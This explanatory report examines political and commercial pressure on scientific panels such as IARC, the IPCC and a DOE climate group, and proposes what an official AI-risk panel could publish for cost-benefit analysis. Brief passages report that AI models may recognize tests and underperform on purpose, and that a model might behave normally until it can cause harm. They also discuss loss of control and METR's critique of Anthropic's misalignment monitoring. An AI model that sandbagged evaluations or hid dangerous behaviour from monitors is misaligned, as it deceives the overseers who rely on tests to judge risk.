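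Individual scientists came under pressure too. Le Monde's *In order to save glyphosate, the Monsanto corporation has undertaken an effort* describes how Monsanto's law firm wrote to the IARC panel's non-American members. IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to intimidate panel members. In the United States, a pesticide trade association complained in 2016 that Peter Infante, an epidemiologist on an EPA panel reviewing glyphosate, was biased against industry. EPA removed him before the panel met and gave no explanation.

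Bayer answered that the plaintiffs' lawyers had "cherry-picked" the documents and that Monsanto had only wanted a fair, science-based discussion. The lawyers did have an interest in a finding against Monsanto. Critics of IARC point to Christopher Portier, a scientist who advised the 2015 panel and later worked with law firms suing Monsanto. IARC says that at the time of the meeting it knew of no contract between Portier and those firms. Evidence of a campaign against a panel does not show that the panel was right, and EPA's disagreement with IARC remains a real scientific dispute.

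IARC stood by its finding, but the finding has lost some of its legal force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal law bars state lawsuits over the missing cancer warning on Roundup's label (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*, 2026). The same month, the Trump administration moved to reduce IARC's influence (Fisher, *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits*, 2026).

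The same administration has also pushed the other way. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued for a decade that glyphosate is dangerous, and in November 2026 an institute in his department published three documents about it. His allies expect them to force new limits. Health Nerd (2026) objects in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the documents contain no new data and give little support for a link with cancer.

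### Governments and the IPCC's summaries

Governments have a formal say in the reports of the IPCC, whose range for climate sensitivity went into the social cost of carbon. Scientists write the chapters, and government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. A single country's objection can hold up the text.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how IPCC delegates and authors handle disagreements about a sentence. They first try to settle the disagreement in a smaller group. If that fails, they can record it or delete the sentence. Authors have some power because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. Delegates once came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative after authors threatened to resign. Authors may also censor themselves by leaving out statements they expect a government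 to reject.

The best-known dispute was in Berlin in April 2014, over the IPCC's summary on limiting climate change. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to write its section on international cooperation, complained to the IPCC's leaders that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the section. His letter was published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). A small group made the cuts in about two hours, late at night. Several of its members, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and the section they were editing assessed their own work.

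Delegates also removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, reports that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those that objected. One deleted chart showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia. Some governments feared that such groupings would weaken their position in the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement.

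The section on cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, but cuts on this scale are unusual in IPCC policymaker summaries. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all of them grew, by 17% to 53%. In the summary it studied most closely, scientists made two-thirds of the changes before the approval session began. One of the four researchers, Christopher Field, had helped to lead the IPCC, so this is partly an insider's view, but anyone can check the word counts.

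Preparation can protect a sensitive finding. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, the passage's authors had heard rumors of the objections and prepared for them. The passage survived, and the findings on total emissions nearly doubled in length, according to Mach and colleagues.

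In 2014, delegates mostly deleted comparisons between countries and judgments about their own agreements. Governments might accept a single probability of AI catastrophe more readily, since it involves no comparison between countries. But they would probably resist it more if it directly determined whether their companies faced costly rules.

### The Energy Department's climate working group

A government that dislikes a panel's findings can appoint another panel. In 2025 the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the official US report on climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then picked five scientists to write a different report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). One was Judith Curry, who had criticized the climate sensitivity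 values behind the social cost of carbon. In their report, published in July 2025, they questioned how severe climate change would be. The EPA used the report in its proposal to remove greenhouse gases from vehicle emission standards, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*.

Within weeks, in September 2025, more than 85 other scientists published a rebuttal over 400 pages long, and the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

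Two advocacy groups sued over a government climate group under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and represent a fair balance of views. A Massachusetts judge ruled in September that the law covered the climate group, but he refused to issue an emergency order because he saw no irreparable harm, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The government later stopped contesting the claim and had to release the climate group's records, which showed at least 18 secret meetings, the reporter Hayley Smith wrote.

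On January 30, 2026, six months after the report, the judge held that the Energy Department had broken the law. He found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had done so, according to Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*. EPA still repealed its endangerment finding on greenhouse gases in February.

### How scientists understate alarming results

Scientists may also lower a figure without outside interference. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They support this mainly by comparing past predictions with what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose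 by 3.3 millimeters a year.

Fear of ridicule may reinforce the habit of understating risks. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused NASA's scientists of causing panic, and a spokesman said that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones.

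The IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise shows how a cautious omission can mislead. The panel knew that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models predicted, but it could not reliably forecast how much the ice flow would speed up. It considered presenting several rough estimates or publishing its range as a probable minimum, but instead assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100.

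The IPCC said that its range for sea-level rise left out rapid ice loss and that the top figure, 0.59 meters, was not an upper bound. But that figure was lower than the 0.88 meters in its 2001 report, and some newspapers reported that the threat had shrunk. Other scientists soon published estimates as high as two meters. A planner who took 0.59 meters as the worst case would make no allowance for rapid ice loss and would build sea walls too low.

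The evidence for a general bias is limited. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only a small share of all climate predictions. One of the four, Michael Oppenheimer, had already criticized the 2007 range, and several of the people who produced it defended it as the best judgment possible at the time. The IPCC has also made errors that overstated the danger. Its first report overestimated warming, and *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts that the 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within a few decades.

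### How well the safeguards have worked

Most scientific panels try to separate the assessment of evidence from policy decisions. IARC leaves regulators to decide what to do about a substance, but it was still drawn into politics because California and thousands of plaintiffs relied directly on its classification. The IPCC had more success in 2014, when government delegates cut material from the summary but the full chapters stayed intact, and the journal *Science* published one of the deleted charts. An agency that used an official estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe could protect itself from similar cuts by working from the scientists' chapters instead of the summary.

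Some IPCC authors wanted to separate scientists from diplomats more firmly. Others, led by Navroz Dubash, replied that government approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports have. But after approving a 2018 summary, the United States stated that its approval did not mean it endorsed all of the findings.

Rules on disclosing interests work only if people obey them. IARC announced two months before the glyphosate meeting that Portier worked part-time for an environmental group, so it let him advise the panel but not take part in its evaluation. Such rules cannot reveal a ghostwriter whose name never appears. Opponents can also use the rules to remove a critic, as the complaint against Infante may illustrate.

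Fixed methods make it harder to choose evidence to suit a conclusion. IARC considers only studies that outsiders can read, a rule that predates its glyphosate review. The rule excluded unpublished results from a large US study of agricultural health. The study's latest published results had found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer in many of the lawsuits. Critics argued that the unpublished results would have changed the classification. IARC replied that the analysis published in 2017 was consistent with the earlier results on lymphoma. Even if the critics were right about the evidence, an exception for one study would have invited requests for others.

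IARC keeps its drafts confidential to protect panel members from interference, but it lets observers attend. Monsanto's observer said the glyphosate meeting had followed the rules, which is useful evidence because the panel's finding went against Monsanto. Still, confidentiality made the process easier to suspect. A Reuters journalist obtained parts of a draft from Monsanto and accused IARC of editing out findings that favored glyphosate. IARC answered that most of the changes concerned a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the panel thought contained too little information to evaluate.

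Publishing dissent could save a finding from deletion, since IPCC rules allow a summary to note that governments disagree. But delegates rarely want the summary to name their country, and usually ask for their objections to go in the minutes instead. Outside review also has a mixed record. Reviewers missed the mistake about Himalayan glaciers, which prompted the IPCC to change its procedures. The most thorough outside criticism of the Energy Department group's report came only after EPA had used it.

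### Which way the pressure would push an AI figure

A panel on AI risk would face pressure in both directions.

| Source of pressure | Likely effect on the figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that a rule would cost money | Down | A lower figure makes the rule harder to justify |
| Large developers with small competitors | Sometimes up | They can afford compliance more easily |
| Governments competing to lead in AI | Down for their own companies, up for rivals | They want to restrain rivals without slowing themselves |
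| Officials who have already chosen a policy | Up or down | They want a figure that supports it |
| Safety campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers | Up | A higher figure helps them raise money or win cases |
| Experts who study AI risk because it worries them | Up | They are more likely to volunteer for the panel |
| Scientists who fear seeming alarmist | Down | They demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion |

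Developers probably have the strongest influence on a panel, because they hold much of the evidence. An AI company can choose which of its internal tests to share, whereas Monsanto had to persuade outside scientists to put their names on its papers. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and finds dangerous behavior in four. If it shows the panel ten tests, including only one of those four, the apparent rate falls from 20% to 10% without anyone making a false statement.

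IARC's rule of considering just public evidence would prevent this kind of selection, but only by excluding most of what developers know. A panel that accepted confidential results would have more evidence, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

Companies also employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems. Excluding them all would leave the panel poorly informed, but including them would mean that some members had a financial interest in the result. IARC's arrangement with Portier suggests a compromise: company experts could answer questions but not write the conclusions. *Intergovernmental or fully independent?*, a paper on designing a panel for drug-resistant infections, similarly recommends clear "zones of independence" from political and commercial influence.

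Scientists' tendency to understate risks may matter less in AI than in climate science, since several prominent AI researchers publicly put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. But Brysse and colleagues suspect that this tendency is stronger in groups that must reach a consensus, so a panel might still publish a lower figure than most of its members believe.

Nobody can predict whether competing pressures would raise or lower a panel's figure overall, so an agency should not adjust the figure for a bias it only suspects. It can instead check whether a plausible bias would change the decision. Suppose a panel puts the chance of losing all 330 million Americans at 1%. If the testing rule removes a tenth of the risk, it passes the cost-benefit test even if the panel's figure is ten times too high. But if the figure is ten times too low, correcting it could reverse the decision on the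 five-year delay, so the agency would need much stronger assurance of the panel's independence before using the figure to decide on the delay.

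## What to ask of an official AI panel

Two international bodies already assess AI risks for governments. Both describe the danger of catastrophe in words in their summaries, so an agency cannot use those descriptions to calculate expected deaths. These bodies could add estimates of how likely a catastrophe is if a particular safeguard fails, or of how much a particular measure would lower the risk. An agency that has to justify a $10 billion testing rule would learn more from either estimate than from a single official probability of catastrophe.

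### What the two bodies publish now

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers evidence published before December 2025. The series began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominate its advisers. The summary defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They also reported that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

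They are more willing to forecast what AI will be able to do. The 2026 edition includes the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI abilities and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. According to the summary, slower, steady and much faster progress are all plausible. An agency can use such scenarios to check whether a rule would work in each, but not to calculate an average benefit.

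Disagreement among the experts probably explains much of this caution. In the series' 2024 interim report, they disagreed about the likelihood of extreme risks such as losing control of AI, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*.

The United Nations General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026. In its summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which act with little supervision, will follow instructions. The summary gives no probability for either statement.

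The panel does cite numbers for the economy. In one survey, the median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to US productivity by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when experts considered the same scenario, so they differed more about AI's effects than about how fast it would advance. Asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, both overall and if AI advances rapidly, would help an agency find out what they disagree about.

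The panel doesn't explain in its summary why it gives no probability of catastrophe, but its list of evidence gaps suggests a reason. The panel says it is "poorly understood" how much AI could help private groups cause a pandemic. The panel also had little time. A speaker at the launch said that the members, appointed in February, had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript.

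The panel describes its mandate as scientific and "not policy-prescriptive", which would not prevent it from estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the mandate excludes military uses of AI, so an agency that adopted a UN figure would have to estimate separately the chance that, for example, an AI system in a military command post starts a war.

The two bodies are not independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report, which the panel cites repeatedly. If both bodies published a 2% probability of catastrophe, the second estimate would add less evidence than one from an independent body.

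The panel has avoided numbers but still attracted alarming headlines. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reported that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause such harm, a statement that would be true whether the probability of harm were one in a billion or 50%.

Demand for an official estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe may grow. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In November, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. If the framework limited how much risk developers may create, as nuclear regulators do for power plants, somebody would have to estimate that risk.

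### Seven things a panel could publish

The table shows how each product the panel might deliver would apply to the testing rule. In this example, the catastrophe kills one million people, a loss of $10 trillion, so the rule's benefits equal its costs if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Unless the panel estimates the rule's effect, the agency assumes the rule removes a tenth of the risk.

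| Product | What the agency can do with it | Evidence it needs | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability: 2% | Calculate a benefit of $20 billion | Estimates of the same event, and a method of combining them | Crediting the rule with removing the whole 2% |
| Range: 0.5% to 5% | Calculate a benefit of $5 billion to $50 billion, which does not settle the decision | Estimates of both ends, and of the chance that the truth lies outside | Quoting only the convenient end |
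| Floor: at least 2% | Show that the benefit is at least $20 billion | An argument that skeptics accept | Treating 2% as the best estimate and rejecting stronger measures |
| Conditional probability: 4% if someone steals a leading AI system | Multiply it by the fall in the chance of theft | Studies of what a thief could do with the system | Quoting 4% without the condition |
| Loss in a scenario: $10 trillion | Calculate the break-even value of 0.1 points | Models of deaths and damage | Choosing only the largest scenario |
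| Risk reduction from the rule: 0.15 points | Calculate a benefit of $15 billion, with no baseline | Trials of whether tests find dangers and developers fix them | Applying the figure to a weaker rule |
| Verbal rating: "low" | Very little, unless the panel gives the word a numerical meaning | A judgment, with or without calculation | Reading a preferred number into the word |

A conditional probability lets the panel and the agency each estimate what they know best. Suppose the agency studies past break-ins and estimates that the rule would lower the chance of a theft over ten years from 20% to 15%. If the panel estimates that a theft has a 4% chance of leading to the catastrophe, the rule would lower the risk by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 percentage points, a benefit of $20 billion. Security engineers can compare the agency's estimates with real thefts. The panel has no precedent for its 4%, but estimating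 it is a narrower task than estimating the chance of catastrophe from AI in general.

This calculation assumes that the thefts the rule prevents are as dangerous as the ones it doesn't. If the rule stopped only amateurs, who couldn't do much with a stolen system, 4% would be too high. The agency should therefore ask for separate estimates for criminals and for foreign intelligence services.

An estimate of the risk reduction would be the most useful, but it is probably the hardest to produce. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI models may recognize when someone is testing them and perform worse on purpose. A trial could then make a testing rule look more effective than it is, because some dangers would stay hidden. A panel should give a range for each measure, which should include an increase in risk if the measure might push work to careless developers.

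### What the word "low" conveys

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely define acceptable risk in words alone. AI companies do describe risk in words. Anthropic, for example, judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this rating in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

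But METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. A risk that is low because models have limited abilities may rise with the next model, while strong safeguards might keep it low for longer. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

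Someone who read only the word "low" would not know what probability Anthropic had in mind. In the example, the testing rule fails a cost-benefit test if "low" means 0.1% and passes if it means 2%. A panel that prefers words to numbers can reduce this problem by defining the words numerically, as the IPCC does with "likely".

### Turning scenarios into numbers

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost. The exercise is part of a program that Congress created in 2002, under which the government shares the cost of very large attacks with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

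In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates and how quickly cloud service returns. Insurers then estimate their total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues put spending on the program at $4 million to $7 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of the testing rule.

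The Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, so an AI version of the exercise would give the agency the size of a loss but not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting, the work of assessing a risk before insuring it, to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. But the exercise as they describe it can correct only exaggerated estimates of loss, not of likelihood.

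Insured losses also leave out much of what a cost-benefit analysis counts. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter and three others, quotes a Treasury scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The Treasury asked insurers to count property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, and allowed them to include only medical expenses in the compensation claims. It did not ask them to value deaths as a regulator would.

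Including deaths in the estimated losses can greatly change the result. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. If an AI disaster caused a loss of that size, the testing rule would have to lower the disaster's probability by about 4 percentage points to break even. If the disaster also killed one million people, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

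Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, which would make it much larger than most terrorist attacks. But they argue that an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, and that in late 2001 people also thought terrorism was uninsurable.

FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, objects to copying the terrorism program for cyberattacks. Congress designed that program to restore coverage that insurers had stopped offering, whereas many insurers sell cyber coverage and worry mainly that one event will hit many customers at once. AI could pose the same problem, since a flaw in one model can affect everyone who uses it. But this objection concerns how the government shares losses, and an agency could still use the yearly estimates.

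Real insurance prices would reflect insurers' judgments about probability. If an insurer charges $5 million a year for $1 billion of coverage, it presumably thinks a full payout is less likely than 1 in 200 a year. But the price gives almost no information about losses above $1 billion, and it would leave out the risk of human extinction because no insurer expects to pay claims afterward. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the government would have to require coverage for catastrophic AI risks.

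Available coverage is also far too small for the $10 trillion loss in the table. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars achievable by 2030, and discusses catastrophic risks separately. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

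### Asking for probabilities as well

*Dark Speculation* proposes a method that would produce probabilities too:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what might cause or prevent each catastrophe.
2. Separate underwriters estimate the probability of each scenario and the loss it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process.

The main problem the paper addresses is that nobody can list every possible AI catastrophe. It divides them into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves some from the last group into the middle one. Analysts who rely only on past events leave out the other two groups, so they tend to understate the risk.

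The total then depends on how many scenarios the team writes. Suppose it writes ten separate scenarios that would each kill one million people, and underwriters give each a 0.06% chance. The total chance is 0.6%, and a testing rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $6 billion. If the team adds ten more scenarios like these, the benefit rises to $12 billion and the rule passes, although the world is no more dangerous. The larger total may be more accurate, but underwriters may overrate vividly described scenarios. A panel could check for this by asking another group to estimate the total directly.

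Other researchers want to estimate risk continuously while an AI system is in use. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that predicts how a system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, the software estimates how much of the difference comes from the system's data, hardware or model, updates its ratings of all three, and can restrict how the system uses them.

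Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm over a stated period, which is what a cost-benefit analysis needs. But they acknowledge that their software does not directly measure the harm or its probability. Someone would have to work out how its ratings relate to deaths, without any past catastrophes to work from. The ratings also cover one system at a time, while the agency needs the combined risk from all the leading developers.

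Monitoring is better suited to frequent failures than to rare catastrophes. Showing with 95% confidence that a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would take about 30,000 years of independent operation without a catastrophe. Running a million copies of a model for eleven days adds up to the same number of years but provides much weaker evidence, because the copies share the same flaws. Monitoring would also detect nothing unusual in a model that behaves normally until it has an opportunity to cause great harm.

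### Should a panel publish one probability?

The best argument for a single official probability is that agencies will otherwise choose their own, or borrow one from a developer or a campaign group. A panel's figure would come with named authors and published reasoning, and every agency could start from it. If the same panel gave 1% one year and 3% the next, governments would also see that its estimate of the risk had risen, and by how much, which they could not see if both reports said only "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

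The best argument against asking the panel for a probability of catastrophe is that the figure would attract most of the attention without showing how much any rule would lower the risk. It would also make agreement seem greater than it is. Governments that disliked the figure could use its weaknesses to dismiss the panel's better-supported findings, such as those on whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

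These objections are stronger against a single figure than against numbers in general. A panel could publish each member's probability estimates for several death tolls, without names, along with conditional probabilities and the expected effects of particular measures. Journalists might still report only the average, but an agency could see whether its decision depends on a few members' answers. The panel would also need the safeguards against political pressure that other scientific bodies have tried.

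### A checklist for the analyst

An analyst who receives an official figure should ask six questions before using it. The table applies them to the UN panel's warning about catastrophic outcomes.

| Item | Question | The UN panel's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Event | How many people die, where, and from what cause? | No death toll; the examples range from biotechnology to fraud, and military uses are excluded |
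| Period | By what date would it happen? | No date |
| Condition | What does the estimate assume about future AI, safeguards and laws? | AI's abilities continue to improve faster than methods of managing the risks |
| Evidence | What supports the estimate, and what would change it? | Mainly AI's growing abilities, and cases in which AI systems broke instructions |
| Spread | How far apart are the experts, and how did the panel combine their views? | Broad consensus on the report; members did not have to endorse every point |
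| Date | When does the evidence end? | About May 2026 |

A 1% chance of catastrophe per year is about a 9.6% chance over ten years, so an agency that mistakes a yearly figure for a ten-year one will undervalue the rule almost tenfold.

The date of the evidence matters because AI changes quickly. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, but in April 2026 it fixed 423 with the help of new AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An estimate based on evidence from 2025 would miss that jump in ability. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*, so an agency may have to ask for an update sooner.

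If the panel doesn't report the spread, the analyst can repeat the calculation with higher and lower probabilities and see whether the decision changes. It is more serious if the panel doesn't define the event or the period. The analyst should then leave the figure out of the calculation, because there is no way to know how many deaths to multiply it by or how many years it covers.
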